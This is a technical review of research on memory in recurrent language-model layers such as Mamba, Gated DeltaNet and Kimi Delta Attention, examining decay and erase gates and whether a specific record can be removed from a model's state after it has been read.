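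In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) aimed to improve Mamba's general performance. Their measurements of the 130-million-parameter version, whose layers are numbered 0 to 23, suggested that layer 20 was a bottleneck. They attributed much of the bottleneck to a bias that helps set Δ. They then searched that layer's activity for components that depend on Δ, and labelled 668 of 768 "Delta-sensitive". After switching these off one at a time to see which mattered most, they multiplied the top 435 by 5 and another 155 by 2.

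The label is somewhat misleading. Mohan and colleagues selected components whose activity varied most across texts, without measuring Δ for each one, and their intervention amplifies activity in the recurrent block without setting Δ itself. They chose the multipliers on general text, and the same settings then served for every benchmark. Average scores on three benchmarks for long texts rose at all three model sizes (in percent, before and after steering):

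| Benchmark | Mamba-130M | Mamba-1.4B | Mamba-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 72.6 → 78.3 | 84.2 → 86.2 | 85.1 → 86.8 |
| Long Range Arena | 52.0 → 60.9 | 56.1 → 63.6 | 65.6 → 67.5 |
| LongBench v2 | 83.8 → 87.3 | 82.6 → 85.9 | 84.4 → 87.1 |

The gains were uneven within each benchmark. On RULER, the smallest model improved from 84% to 92% at finding a sentence hidden in a text and from 66.7% to 76% at answering questions, but stayed at 67% on tasks that combine information. On LongBench v2, the model's accuracy was already 100%, and the average rose mainly because a confidence score went from 22.0% to 36.6%. The texts were short for benchmarks of this kind, at 1,000 tokens for RULER, 256 for LongBench v2 and 100 for Long Range Arena.

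The abstract gives an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, but the number of models is doubtful. The description of the experiment mentions five models besides Mamba-130M, for a total of six, but then names six others. One of these is "Steered Mamba", which is Mamba-130M with the intervention already applied, so the total is seven only if that counts as a separate model.

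The controls are also less favourable than the averages. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, Mamba-130M scored 72.5% both without steering and with steering at layer 20. Steering a neighbouring layer lowered the score to between 59% and 69%. Within layer 20, amplifying random components gave 67%, and amplifying those with high variance gave 33.5%. The second result is odd because the researchers had used high variance to pick the Delta-sensitive components. In this comparison, steering the right target avoided a drop in the score but brought no gain, although the paper elsewhere reports an improvement of 17.5% on the same benchmark.

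This method does not remove chosen content. When Mohan and colleagues disrupted the Delta-sensitive components, perplexity rose on all nine kinds of facts they tested, by 46% for continents and up to 475% for capitals. The disruption broadly damaged the model's use of facts, whereas rank-one edits of Mamba's weights target a single fact.

In *SurgicalMamba*, Oh and Sun (2026) altered the step size Δ in a Mamba-2 model that identifies the current phase of an operation at every frame of a video. Some phases last minutes and others seconds. A decay fast enough to clear out the previous phase during a short one would also erode information the model needs to retain during a long one. Oh and Sun added a small network that outputs a number λ between 0 and 1, and multiplied Δ by 1 + λ. They trained the network to raise λ around phase boundaries marked by human annotators, mostly just after each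 one.

If the ordinary decay per frame is exp(−a), a write that is n frames old and has crossed k boundaries survives at a strength of

exp(−an) × exp(−aM)ᵏ

where M is the total of λ around one boundary. Without the second factor, two writes of the same age always fade equally. With it, a write from the previous phase fades more than an equally old write from the current one. In this model, a is about 0.083, so the state normally keeps 92% per frame. Halving what remains from earlier phases takes an M of about 8.3, which means roughly eight seconds with λ at its maximum. All the content from before the boundary shrinks by the same factor, while the frames around the boundary enter at up to double strength.

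On 40 videos of gallbladder removals, the full model's predicted phases overlapped with the true ones by 82.7%, compared with 81.1% without λ. That difference is much smaller than the variation between videos. Accuracy also varied more between videos without λ, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points instead of 3.7. Oh and Sun aimed to improve phase recognition and did not test whether information from an earlier phase could still be read from the state. In text, the method would need marked boundaries, such as the ends of documents. An operator who wants nothing to carry over a known boundary can reset the whole state to zero instead.

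### Why a trained model may keep too much

Chen and colleagues found that Mamba-2 makes little use of its decay. The released models were trained on texts of 8,000 tokens, and up to that length all but the smallest could repeat a five-digit passkey hidden in filler almost perfectly. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero, even when the passkey came near the end. A model that had only forgotten old text should still have found a recent passkey, so they concluded that old content was interfering with new content.

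The decay factors support this. In one layer, three of the eight heads that Chen and colleagues plotted still held more than 99.7% of the first token's write after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, a head would take nearly two million tokens to lose half of it.

Their explanation is that the state is too large for the training texts. The model is trained only to predict well within the training length. If the state can hold a whole training text without harmful collisions, the model gains nothing by fading old content and may predict slightly better by keeping everything. The problem appears only on longer texts.

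Chen and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they trained a model with 370 million parameters on texts of only 512 tokens. Early in training, it could find passkeys in longer texts. With more training, it lost this ability while improving on texts of up to 512 tokens. Second, they trained models of different sizes on texts of different lengths and then tested them on a million tokens. They counted a model as having learned to forget if its prediction error never exceeded twice its maximum within the training length. The minimum training length needed for this increased linearly with state size. The largest model, with 780 million parameters, still failed with training texts shorter than 128,000 tokens, and the researchers did not have the resources to train on longer ones.

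Training on longer texts is thus one remedy, and it can leave the model's long-range recall intact. After further training, the 370-million-parameter model retrieved passkeys with near-perfect accuracy from texts of 256,000 tokens. But the filler in this test is repetitive, so the state had little else to store.

Chen and colleagues also tried remedies that need no training. One multiplied every decay factor by 0.9999 and every B by 0.75. Over 10,000 tokens, the added decay alone reduces a write to 37% of what it would otherwise be. Another took the state from a fixed number of tokens ago, applied the decay since then and subtracted the result from the current state, leaving only the writes inside a sliding window. Both reduced the breakdown on long texts, as did LongMamba, an earlier method that divides Δ by a constant. The first remedy and LongMamba made predictions on short texts worse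 because they weaken every write. LongMamba's success is a slight problem for the explanation, since a smaller Δ slows forgetting, but its weaker writes may have relieved the overload instead.

These remedies are meant to restore general performance on long texts, but the sliding window can also erase content by age, since it deletes every write older than the window from the layer's state. In deeper layers, the remaining writes still carry indirect influence from the older text.

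The finding means that someone who wants a record erased can't rely on it to decay on its own. A diagnosis from the start of a consultation may remain in some heads at almost full strength thousands of tokens later, even if the model can no longer answer questions about it.

### Late gates and lost numbers

Recall can be poor even when the state is not overfull. In the phone-book test, the name to look up comes before the entries, so the model only has to keep ten digits. Yarden and colleagues still saw accuracy fall as the phone book grew, and they attribute this to the order in which layers work. Each layer computes Δ from its own representation of the current token, which gains information about the earlier text only gradually from layer to layer.

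When the word "target" preceded the right entry, a simple classifier trained on the token's representation could tell that entry from the others after one or two layers. Without the word, its performance levelled off only after nearly ten layers. The Δ values took roughly another ten layers to reflect the difference. Yet copying better Δ values into the model helped mainly in the early and middle layers. Many of the layers that matter most for storing the number therefore set Δ before the information that should guide it is available.

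This complements the findings of Chen and colleagues. Training on short texts does little to teach a model to discard old content, and late information makes it worse at selecting which new content to store. The delay could also weaken an instruction given in advance, such as a request not to retain the diagnosis that follows, although Yarden and colleagues did not test such instructions.

Mamba models lose information unevenly. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) ran passages of 4 to 256 tokens through models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then trained a second Mamba to reconstruct each passage from the final state alone. For the smallest model, the overlap between the passage and its reconstruction, measured by an F1 score where 100 is perfect, fell from 98.6 at 4 tokens to 66.6 at 256.

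On news text, the smallest model's reconstructions left out 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of organisation names, compared with 22.7% and 12.3% for the largest model. Mathematical text scored 41.6 at 256 tokens, compared with 69.7 for ordinary web pages, and sequences of random numbers scored 0.5. Tweets in African American Vernacular English scored 59.7, while versions of the same tweets in Standard American English scored 65.3.

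Hossain and colleagues link these losses to rarity in the training data. In a sample of that data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner (a word such as "the") occurred about 16,000 times. Determiners were also the words the reconstructions omitted least. This is a correlation across word classes, and the researchers had no comparable counts for dialects. If it holds more widely, the doses and dates in a medical conversation would become unreadable sooner than its common words, regardless of what the physician had asked the model to forget.

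The reconstructions also depend on the second model's skill. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some omissions may be its mistakes, so a number missing from a reconstruction may still be in the state.

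## Erase and write gates in delta-rule networks

The erase gate of a delta-rule network acts at a single key, whereas decay in Mamba-2 fades a head's entire memory. It is the memory gate closest to a delete command, but it can erase one item without affecting others only if their keys don't overlap with the erased key.

### Read, subtract, write

For each token, a delta-rule layer computes a key k, a value v and a gate β between 0 and 1. It scales the key to length 1, so that kᵀk = 1, and updates the state in three steps:

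1. It reads the value currently stored at the key, which is Sk.
2. It subtracts a share β of that value at the same key, which leaves S − β(Sk)kᵀ.
3. It writes the same share of the new value there by adding βvkᵀ.

Together, the steps give

S′ = S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

A query at k now returns S′k = (1 − β)Sk + βv, which is the old value when β = 0 and the new value when β = 1. If β = 1 and v = 0, the query returns zero, so the layer has erased what it held at k. Hatamizadeh and colleagues point out that the update is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖Sk − v‖², with β as the learning rate.

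A trained layer never performs exactly this erasure on its own, because the function that computes β keeps it strictly below 1 and the current token normally supplies some value to write. An engineer who wants a pure erase has to override both β and the value.

### How overlapping keys spread the damage

A small state might map keys of two numbers to values of one number. If a query at k₁ = (1, 0) returns 5 and a query at k₂ = (0, 1) returns 10, the state is (5, 10). Erasing at k₁ changes the state to (0, 10), and a query at k₂ still returns 10.

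If the second key is (0.6, 0.8), the state that returns the same two values is (5, 8.75), because 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 8.75 = 10. Erasing at k₁ changes this state to (0, 8.75), so the second query returns 0.8 × 8.75 = 7 instead of 10. A decay factor of one half would halve both values in either case.

| Operation | Value at k₁ | Second value, key (0, 1) | Second value, key (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
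| None | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Erase at k₁ | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Decay of one half | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |

The size of the damage follows from the update. For any query q, the output changes by

S′q − Sq = β(k·q)(v − Sk)

Here k·q, the overlap between the two addresses, is 0.6 in the example, and v − Sk, the change made at k, is −5. Their product is −3, so the second value falls from 10 to 7. Replacing the 5 with a 4 would have lowered the second value by only 0.6. An edit therefore does the most harm to other values when it removes a large value whose address overlaps heavily with theirs.

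Two random keys of 128 numbers overlap by only about 0.07 on average, but the keys of similar records may be much closer. If one conversation mentions two patients' diagnoses in the same wording, erasing one diagnosis could well damage the other.

### Decay for the whole state or for each channel

Later designs all modify the same update. In the table, D holds a separate decay factor for each key channel (each column of the state), and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element.

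| Design | New state |
|---|---|
| DeltaNet | S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | SD(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | SD(I − (b⊙k)kᵀ) + (w⊙v)kᵀ |
| Erase-then-Delta Attention | SD(I − γeeᵀ)(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ |
| Query-derived erase direction | SD(I − akᵀ) + (w⊙v)kᵀ |
| Kronecker delta rule | SD − β(vᵀSDk)vkᵀ + cvkᵀ |

DeltaNet can remove old content only by writing to the same key again. Gated DeltaNet, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds one decay factor α per head, so the layer can also clear out a whole topic without writing to each key. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the recurrent layer in Kimi Linear, gives each key channel its own decay factor, so it can keep some features of the past for a long time while dropping others quickly.

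This finer decay makes a later erase less exact. Suppose a layer with an empty state stores the value 10 at the key (0.6, 0.8), so the state becomes (6, 8). Gated DeltaNet with α = 0.5 reduces this to (3, 4), and an erase at the original key removes all of it. If KDA halves only the first channel, the state becomes (3, 8), and the same erase leaves (−1.92, 1.44). A query at the original key then returns zero, which suggests the item is gone, but a query at (1, 0) returns −1.92.

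The decay has, in effect, changed the item's address. Erasing along the direction (3, 8), scaled to length 1, would remove the item completely, but finding that direction requires knowing every decay factor since the write.

Later delta steps also shift stored content between channels. In Ramesh's example, a contribution starts entirely in the first of two channels, as (1, 0). One step with a decay of one half, β = 0.5, and a key spread evenly over both channels turns it into (3/8, −1/8), so the second channel now holds part of a record that was written only to the first.

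### Separate gates for erasing and writing

Because KDA erases and writes with the same β, it can't add a detail at full strength without disturbing what it already holds at the same key. Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces β with two vectors. The erase gate b has one number per key channel and weights the key the layer uses to read old content. The write gate w has one number per value channel and selects which parts of the new value enter the state. The layer can therefore erase without writing by closing w, or add without erasing by closing b.

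Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared the designs at 1.3 billion parameters, training each on 100 billion tokens with the same recipe and state size. The clearest differences were in tests that hide a short fact (a "needle") in a long text and ask for it afterwards. Accuracy at 4,000 tokens, in percent, was:

| Test | Gated DeltaNet | KDA | Gated DeltaNet-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle in natural text | 87.2 | 89.0 | 93.0 |
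| One needle with a hard-to-guess value | 60.6 | 26.2 | 31.8 |
| One needle among several similar keys | 27.8 | 28.0 | 37.8 |

A better erase should help most on the task in the last row, because the layer has to keep competing items apart, and Gated DeltaNet-2 leads there by about ten points. On hard-to-guess values, Gated DeltaNet-2 scores far below Gated DeltaNet at this length, although it led by 89.8% to 54.2% at 2,000 tokens.

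They also trained variants to see which parts of the design mattered. One kept both gate vectors but dropped the subtraction, so the layer only added to a decaying state. It scored 30.9% on the several-keys test, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text was only slightly worse, at 16.28 compared with 15.90. The subtraction therefore matters much more for telling items apart than for ordinary prediction. Averaging the erase gate to a single number lowered the several-keys score to 30.6%, while averaging the write gate lowered it only to 35.2%. Letting the erase gate go up to 2, so that it could subtract more than the state held, brought no consistent gain.

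A larger comparison used hybrid models with 31.6 billion parameters (3.2 billion active per token), trained on 300 billion tokens. Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 62.67 on tests of knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense, compared with 61.25 for KDA. None of these tests required the model to find a specific piece of information in a long text.

Other groups have had less success with the design. In *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) trained purely recurrent models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. At 4,000 tokens, their Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 26.6% with several keys, compared with 28.0% for Gated DeltaNet, and 72.8% with one needle in natural text, compared with 96.0%. They trained on longer sequences (8,000 tokens instead of 4,000), so this is not an exact replication, but it makes the ten-point lead look fragile.

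*Gated Slot Attention-2* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested the separation of the gates more directly, in a design that links two memories. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, separating the gates in both memories raised the average single-needle score from 68.2% to 72.8%. Separating them in only one memory did not help, with scores of 68.0% and 65.3% depending on which memory.

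### An erase that makes the state grow

Gated DeltaNet-2 reads old content along b⊙k but subtracts it along k, so when these directions differ, an erase can add to the state. The older designs with one shared gate do not have this defect.

For example, suppose the key is (0.6, 0.8) and the state is (0.8, −0.6). The state holds nothing at this key, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so an erase with a shared β would read zero and subtract zero. If the erase gate is instead 1 for the first channel and practically 0 for the second, the layer reads along (0.6, 0), gets 0.48 and subtracts 0.48 times the key, which leaves (0.512, −0.984). A query at the key now returns −0.48, and the state's length has grown from 1 to about 1.11, even though the layer wrote no new value and the gates stayed between 0 and 1.

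Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, prove that such gains can compound from token to token without limit, even if the layer writes nothing after the first token. They also found the problem in practice with sequences of 64,000 tokens, where 3 of 8 pretraining runs and 4 of 8 post-training runs failed because the training loss stopped being a valid number. All five models that entered post-training after successful pretraining completed it.

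They then replayed the sequence that had triggered one of the failures, and the state grew until it overflowed at token 52,736. In a second replay, they switched off all writes after the first 64 tokens and left the keys, gates and decay factors unchanged. The state of Gated DeltaNet-2 kept growing, while those of Gated DeltaNet and KDA decayed. Before the overflow, nearly all the content of the failing state had collapsed into a single direction, so it could barely keep separate items apart. The training loss was a poor warning sign, since one run finished normally even though a number in its state had reached about 3 × 10³⁶.

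Stable Gated DeltaNet-2 fixes this by using the same vector, √b⊙k, for both reading and subtracting. In the example above, this shortens (0.8, −0.6) to (0.512, −0.6). But the layer would then also write along √b⊙k, so a closed erase gate would block writing too. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second write path, which is stronger in channels that decay faster.

At 1.6 billion parameters and about 83 billion training tokens, the stable version raised the average RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 4.82 to 11.62 in purely recurrent models. KDA scored 9.96, so much of the gain recovers performance lost with the separate gates. In hybrids, the score rose only from 8.57 to 8.78. The main comparison used one training run per model. Two simpler remedies existed by October 2026. One strengthens the decay whenever an erase could amplify the state. The other, which Hatamizadeh added to the published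 code, limits how much the erase gate can vary between channels.

The same arithmetic applies when an engineer overrides the erase gate. Opening only the channels that seem to carry a record can create new content at the key, and repeating such overrides could make that content grow. Setting every channel of b to the same value avoids both problems.

### Erasing at a different address

All the designs so far erase at the key they write to. If a text says that a meeting has moved and the network stores the new room under a new key, the old room stays in the state under its own key until it decays or another token uses that key.

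*Erase-then-Delta Attention* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the layer a second address, e, with its own gate γ. After the usual decay, the layer removes a share γ of what it holds at e, then does an ordinary delta step at k. The erase comes first so that it can't remove what the token has just written. For example, with no decay, e = (1, 0), γ = 1, k = (0, 1), β = 1 and a new value of 7, one token changes the state from (5, 10) to (0, 7). Gated DeltaNet would need two tokens for this.

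The overlap formula still holds at the second address. The erase changes the output for a query q by −γ(e·q) times what the layer held at e, so it also affects the outputs for similar keys. For training, Li and colleagues compute the extra erase as an additional delta step with a value of zero. An engineer could apply the same kind of step to the state of any delta-rule model from outside, with a key of their choosing. This follows from the equations, but none of the papers on these designs tests it as a way to delete stored information.

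Li and colleagues compared hybrid models with three recurrent layers for each attention layer, all trained on 400 billion tokens. At 2.5 billion parameters, Erase-then-Delta Attention averaged 28.44 on six general benchmarks, ahead of Gated DeltaNet-2 (28.14), KDA (27.81) and Gated DeltaNet (27.58). At 25 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion were active, it averaged 49.38, compared with 48.31 for KDA. After another 80 billion tokens of training on longer texts, its lead over KDA shrank to 0.14 points (58.45 against 58.31).

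On RULER, the larger model scored higher than KDA and Gated DeltaNet from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and close to them from 32,000 to 128,000. The attention layers can also find needles, so these scores don't measure the recurrent state alone. The new layer also computes its decay with a different formula from KDA's, so the second address may not account for the whole difference.

In their measurements inside the model, the second address was nearly unrelated to the write key, with an average overlap of 0.105, not far from that of random directions. In heads whose decay factor averaged at least 0.9, which would otherwise keep old content for a long time, the extra erase accounted for 69.1% of the combined strength of decay and both erases. This figure compares gate settings and does not measure how much content the layer removed.

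Li and colleagues also replaced the learned address with other addresses and measured how much the erase step changed the layer's current output. The average change was 6.4% with the learned address, 14.3% with a random one and 22.3% with the write key. The smaller change with the learned address is compatible with clearing stale content, but also with erasing at addresses that hold little. When Li and colleagues tried to read old values back from the keys at which the model had written them, KDA did better.

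*The Query Knows What to Forget* (Gupta, Das and Gupta, 2026) addresses the interference that a query picks up when it resembles several stored keys. The overlap formula shows that an erase at the current key cannot change what the state returns to any query orthogonal to that key. The paper therefore adds part of the query to the vector that the layer uses to read old content. In the table of updates, this vector is a = b⊙k + λd, where d is the part of the gated query b⊙q orthogonal to k, and λ is a small learned strength.

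The layer still subtracts along k. It measures the interfering content along d and stores a correction at k, which affects the output only if the query also overlaps with k. The interfering content remains in memory, and a query orthogonal to k returns exactly what it would have without the correction. If used for deletion, this erase direction would hide content from some queries and leave it fully readable to others.

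It did improve recall in small models with 340 million parameters, trained on 15 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. When the models had to retrieve one needle from 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 91.6% in one training run and from 50.6% to 84.2% in another. Replacing the query with a fixed random direction gave 66.0% in the first run but 82.0% in the second, so using the query had a clear advantage at this length only in the first run. The results for the erase gate and the orthogonal projection were inconclusive.

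Gupta and colleagues also changed λ without retraining in two models that differed only in their random seed. In one model, accuracy at 16,000 tokens was 55.0% with the correction switched off, 65.6% at its trained strength and 73.0% at double strength. In the other, no setting changed accuracy by more than 2.4 points.

### A rule in which the values must match too

The ordinary delta rule removes whatever is stored at a key. The Kronecker delta rule of Hartl and colleagues first computes vᵀSk, a single number that measures how strongly the state S associates the current key k with the current value v. It then corrects only that association, using β to set the erase strength and a separate gate c to set the write strength.

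Updating the current pair changes another stored pair's association in proportion to the overlap of their keys times the overlap of their values. If the keys overlap by 0.6 and the values by 0.5, the factor is 0.3, rather than the 0.6 from key overlap alone. If either the keys or the values are orthogonal, the other association doesn't change. This protects only the part of the answer that points along the other pair's own value, so a query at the other key can still pick up some of the current value.

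This precision makes records harder to delete and correct, because erasing a record requires knowing its value as well as its key. Suppose a state holds "pneumonia" under the key for a patient's diagnosis, and the conversation replaces it with "bronchitis". An ordinary delta step with β = 1 subtracts the old diagnosis, whatever it was. If the two values are orthogonal, a Kronecker step erases nothing, because the state holds no association between the key and "bronchitis". It still adds the new value, so a query then returns the sum of both diagnoses.

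Hartl and colleagues suspect that a related build-up at recurring keys caused their model's weakest result. With one needle in repetitive filler at 4,000 tokens, it scored 66.2%, while Gated DeltaNet scored 100%. But with a hard-to-guess value in natural text, it scored 73.4%, compared with 54.8% for Gated DeltaNet. Their theory also predicts that with independent keys and values, no decay, and values of 128 numbers, the slowest-fading content lasts at least 128 times as long as under the ordinary delta rule.

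They also trained a version in which β controls both erasing and writing. Its average needle score at 4,000 tokens was 46.9%, compared with 59.5% for separate gates. At 8,000 tokens the difference was only about one point, and the shared gate was slightly better at predicting ordinary text. Separate gates therefore seem to help retrieval in some settings. They report no instability with the shared gate, and the instability that Zhang and colleagues found came from separating the gates channel by channel.

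### Why better recall does not show that deletion works

Training adjusts these gates to predict the next token with limited memory. An erase lowers the training loss if it frees room for something the model will need. The objective has no term for removing a record that a user has named, and no penalty for a trace that remains after an erase. Needle tests have the same bias because they measure whether a model returns the requested item, not whether another item has gone. A model can score well by keeping everything and storing items separately, which would make a deleted record easier to recover.

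To remove a specific record with the erase gate, an operator first has to find the record's keys. A record usually covers several tokens, each with its own key in every head of every recurrent layer, and decay and later updates will have changed the stored content. Even with the right keys, the resulting state may differ from the one the model would have had if it had never stored the record.

Erasing a record can leave a very different state from never having seen it, as an example with a two-number state shows. The state starts empty, and β = 1 throughout. The layer writes 5 at key (1, 0), then 10 at key (0.6, 0.8), which brings the state to (9.2, 5.6). An operator then erases at (1, 0), leaving (0, 5.6). A query at the first key now returns 0, and a query at the second returns 4.48 instead of 10. If the layer had never seen the first record, its state would be (6, 8). The second key would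 still return 10, and the first would return 6 because the two keys overlap.

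## Removing one record from a state that has already absorbed it

In the last example, erasing at a record's key left the state at (0, 5.6), but a layer that had never read the record would hold (6, 8). The operator could have reached that state exactly by saving a copy of what the record changed.

Just after the first write the state is (5, 0), and without the record it would still be (0, 0). Ramesh calls the difference a receipt. The second write, at the key (0.6, 0.8), removes whatever the layer holds at that key, including part of the first record, so the receipt needs the same removal. Reading (5, 0) at that key gives 3, and subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4). Subtracting this updated receipt from the final state of (9.2, 5.6) gives (6, 8), the state the layer would have reached without the first record, whereas subtracting the original receipt would give (4.2, 5.6).

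Ramesh calls updating the receipt in this way "transport". It works here because the example assumes that the layer makes the same second write whether or not it has read the first record. That assumption usually doesn't hold in real models.

Removing a record should leave the model in the state it would have reached if it had never stored that record. Other researchers also judge deletions by this standard. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) measure how much each part of a context contributes to a model's predictions. When they delete a passage from a transformer's context, they also recompute every later cache entry.

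### Later tokens add new differences

Suppose a state consists of one number, which is 2 after the record and would be 1 without it, so the receipt is 1. At the next token, the model keeps all of the old state in both cases, but it adds 1 if it has read the record and 0 if it hasn't. The state ends at 3 with the record and at 1 without it. Subtracting the receipt from 3 gives 2, which is still 1 higher than if the record had never been stored. Ramesh calls these additional differences in later writes "forcing".

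The general case follows from the recurrence Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Aₜ + Uₜ, where A is the transition and U is the write. Mark the run that includes the record with + and the run that omits it with −, and let Rₜ = Sₜ⁺ − Sₜ⁻ be the difference between their states. Subtracting one recurrence from the other, then adding and subtracting Sₜ₋₁⁻Aₜ⁺, gives

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁Aₜ⁺ + Fₜ

Fₜ = Sₜ₋₁⁻(Aₜ⁺ − Aₜ⁻) + (Uₜ⁺ − Uₜ⁻)

The term Rₜ₋₁Aₜ⁺ carries the old difference forward. Fₜ is the forcing at token t, which arises when the record changes that token's transition or its write. If the record ends at token m and the deletion request arrives after token n, repeating this step gives

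Rₙ = RₘAₘ₊₁⁺⋯Aₙ⁺ + Σ FₛAₛ₊₁⁺⋯Aₙ⁺

where the sum runs over every token s after the record. The term with Rₘ is the transported receipt. Subtracting it from the current state therefore reaches the never-stored state if and only if the sum is zero. This is Ramesh's theorem.

The sum can be zero even when its terms are nonzero, because they can cancel. But checking whether it is zero requires the run in which the record was never stored, and that run already produces the desired state. The theorem therefore explains why a correction fails but doesn't provide a faster way to delete the record.

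The equations also show where forcing begins. In the first layer of a modern recurrent model, a token's keys, values and gates depend only on that token and a few neighbours, but deeper layers receive inputs that the record has already changed. In some tests, Ramesh found no forcing in the first recurrent layer of Kimi Linear. An LSTM would have forcing even in its first layer, because its gates depend on the layer's own previous output.

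### The correction that each update rule needs

If there is no forcing, the update rule determines what an operator has to do to the receipt:

| Update rule | Later transitions | Correction to the receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Additive writes | Leave old state unchanged | None |
| Decay | Shrink each channel separately | Multiply each channel by its later decay factors |
| Delta rule with decay | Shrink channels and mix them | Apply every later transition in order |

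Ramesh calls the running product of decay factors a diagonal ledger. It needs only one number per channel (or one per head in Mamba-2), but it fails once the delta rule mixes the channels.

The receipt (1, 0), which became (3/8, −1/8) in the previous section, shows why. A decay of one half first reduces it to (1/2, 0). The key is (1, 1)/√2, so with β = 0.5 the delta step subtracts a quarter of the sum of both channels from each channel. Here the sum is 1/2, so each loses 1/8. A ledger can only multiply the second channel's 0 by a factor, which leaves it at 0 instead of −1/8. An operator has to apply the full transitions in order, because swapping two of them usually changes the result.

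Ramesh tested the three rules by placing two different texts of equal length after the same record and comparing the record's contribution to the state. With purely additive writes, the contributions were the same apart from rounding. With decay, they differed by up to 10.9%, and the ledger removed the difference. With the full delta rule, they differed by 12% to 49%, and still differed by 8% to 49% with the ledger.

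Plain subtraction works if a memory is additive and the record cannot affect later writes. In *Kathleen Remembers*, Fountzoulas (2026) built such a memory for a small recurrent model that reads text byte by byte. Its keys come from the last seven bytes of text and its write gate from the last 16, so a record can change only the writes that immediately follow it. With five facts in memory, subtracting the writes of one fact reduced accuracy on that fact to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the other four was 84.1%. At four times the training length, the figures were 3.1% and 84.5%.

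This independence limits the memory's usefulness, because a key built from a few bytes can retrieve an exact string but cannot reflect what the earlier text was about. When Fountzoulas attached the same kind of memory to a word-level model, the memory brought almost no benefit. The test also checked only the answers and did not compare the whole model with the state it would have been in if the record had never been stored.

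### How much a transported receipt removes

To check the arithmetic of transport in Kimi Linear, Ramesh started from a state that had never stored the record, but fed it the keys, values and gates from the run that contained the record. This removes the forcing by construction. Transport then predicted the remaining difference to within about six parts in a million.

With the model's real inputs, the correction removed very little. Ramesh made 36 measurements, each after about 180 tokens of later text. The record had changed the state by a median of 15.0% of its size, and 12.6% remained after the correction. The gates for later tokens differed by a median of 2.5% between the runs with and without the record, while the values differed by 24.6%. The record had therefore changed what later tokens wrote much more than it had changed the gates.

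In a longer test, Ramesh followed synthetic patient records with up to 4,096 tokens of other text. Immediately after a record, the state differed from the never-stored state by a median of 30.8%. After 4,096 tokens the medians were:

| Correction | Difference from the never-stored state |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Original receipt subtracted | 27.5% |
| Receipt subtracted after applying the ledger | 6.0% |
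| Receipt subtracted after full transport | 4.4% |

Subtracting the original receipt was much worse than leaving the state alone. The receipt records a large difference that had mostly faded by then, so subtracting it at full size left a large error in the opposite direction. Full transport did not cause this error but was hardly better than no edit, because most of the remaining difference came from forcing.

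Reprocessing only the start of the later text did not help much either. Ramesh restored a checkpoint from before the record, reprocessed the first part of the later text without the record, and used transport for the rest. Reprocessing an eighth of the text left 77% of the original difference, and reprocessing half left 56%.

### Four ways to forget a record in Kimi Linear

The distance between two states does not show whether anyone can recover the deleted record. Ramesh tested this in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model, using 40 synthetic contexts for evaluation and another 40 to calibrate a detection test. Each context held three records to keep, then one to delete, then 128 or 1,024 tokens of neutral text. The records imitated entries from settings such as shipping, laboratories and warehouses, and each contained a distinctive code. Ramesh fixed the contexts, prompts and analysis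 rules before running the model.

The experiment compared eleven conditions. Three were unedited runs with the record present, with it absent, and with it absent in an independent repeat. Ramesh also tried masking the record's attention entries, three forms of receipt subtraction (unchanged, with the ledger, and with full transport), and masking combined with full transport. The last three were replay, an instruction to forget the record, and a neutral instruction of the same length. Masking stops the attention layers from reading the record's own cache entries but leaves the recurrent state as it was.

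The detection test used a candidate-scoring adversary who knew the record's identifier and code. The adversary averaged the log probabilities the model gave to the code across three fixed prompts. The threshold for raising an alarm was set using calibration contexts without the record, and it gave a false alarm in 3 of 40 cases on the evaluation contexts.

| Condition | Exact code returned, of 40 | Detection AUC | Contexts flagged, of 40 |
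|---|---|---|---|
| Record present | 40 | 1.000 | 40 |
| Instruction to forget | 33 | 1.000 | 40 |
| Full transport alone | 40 | 1.000 | 40 |
| Attention masking | 0 | 0.740 | 12 |
| Masking and full transport | 0 | 0.519 | 3 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.500 | 3 |
| Never stored | 0 | 0.500 | 3 |

The instruction to forget had almost no effect. With the record present, each token of the code was about 25 times as likely as in the never-stored state, and after the instruction it was still about 23 times as likely. Masking stopped the model from returning any code, but the tokens were still about 1.6 times as likely as in the never-stored state. This let the attacker do clearly better than chance, though the size of the advantage is uncertain (the 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.695 to 0.809).

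Adding transport to masking removed most of the signal that the attacker could use, even though transport left an average of 70% of the difference between the recurrent state and its target in these contexts. Much of that difference therefore seems to have had little to do with the code, at least for these three prompts.

Ramesh found no numerical difference between replay and the never-stored run in any of the 80 contexts. The comparison covered 80 recurrent and convolution arrays, 14 attention arrays, seven position counters and the scores for every possible next token. Some agreement is expected because replay repeats the same computation from a saved point. The test shows that the checkpoint included everything the model needed when the software, arithmetic and division of the text into chunks stayed the same.

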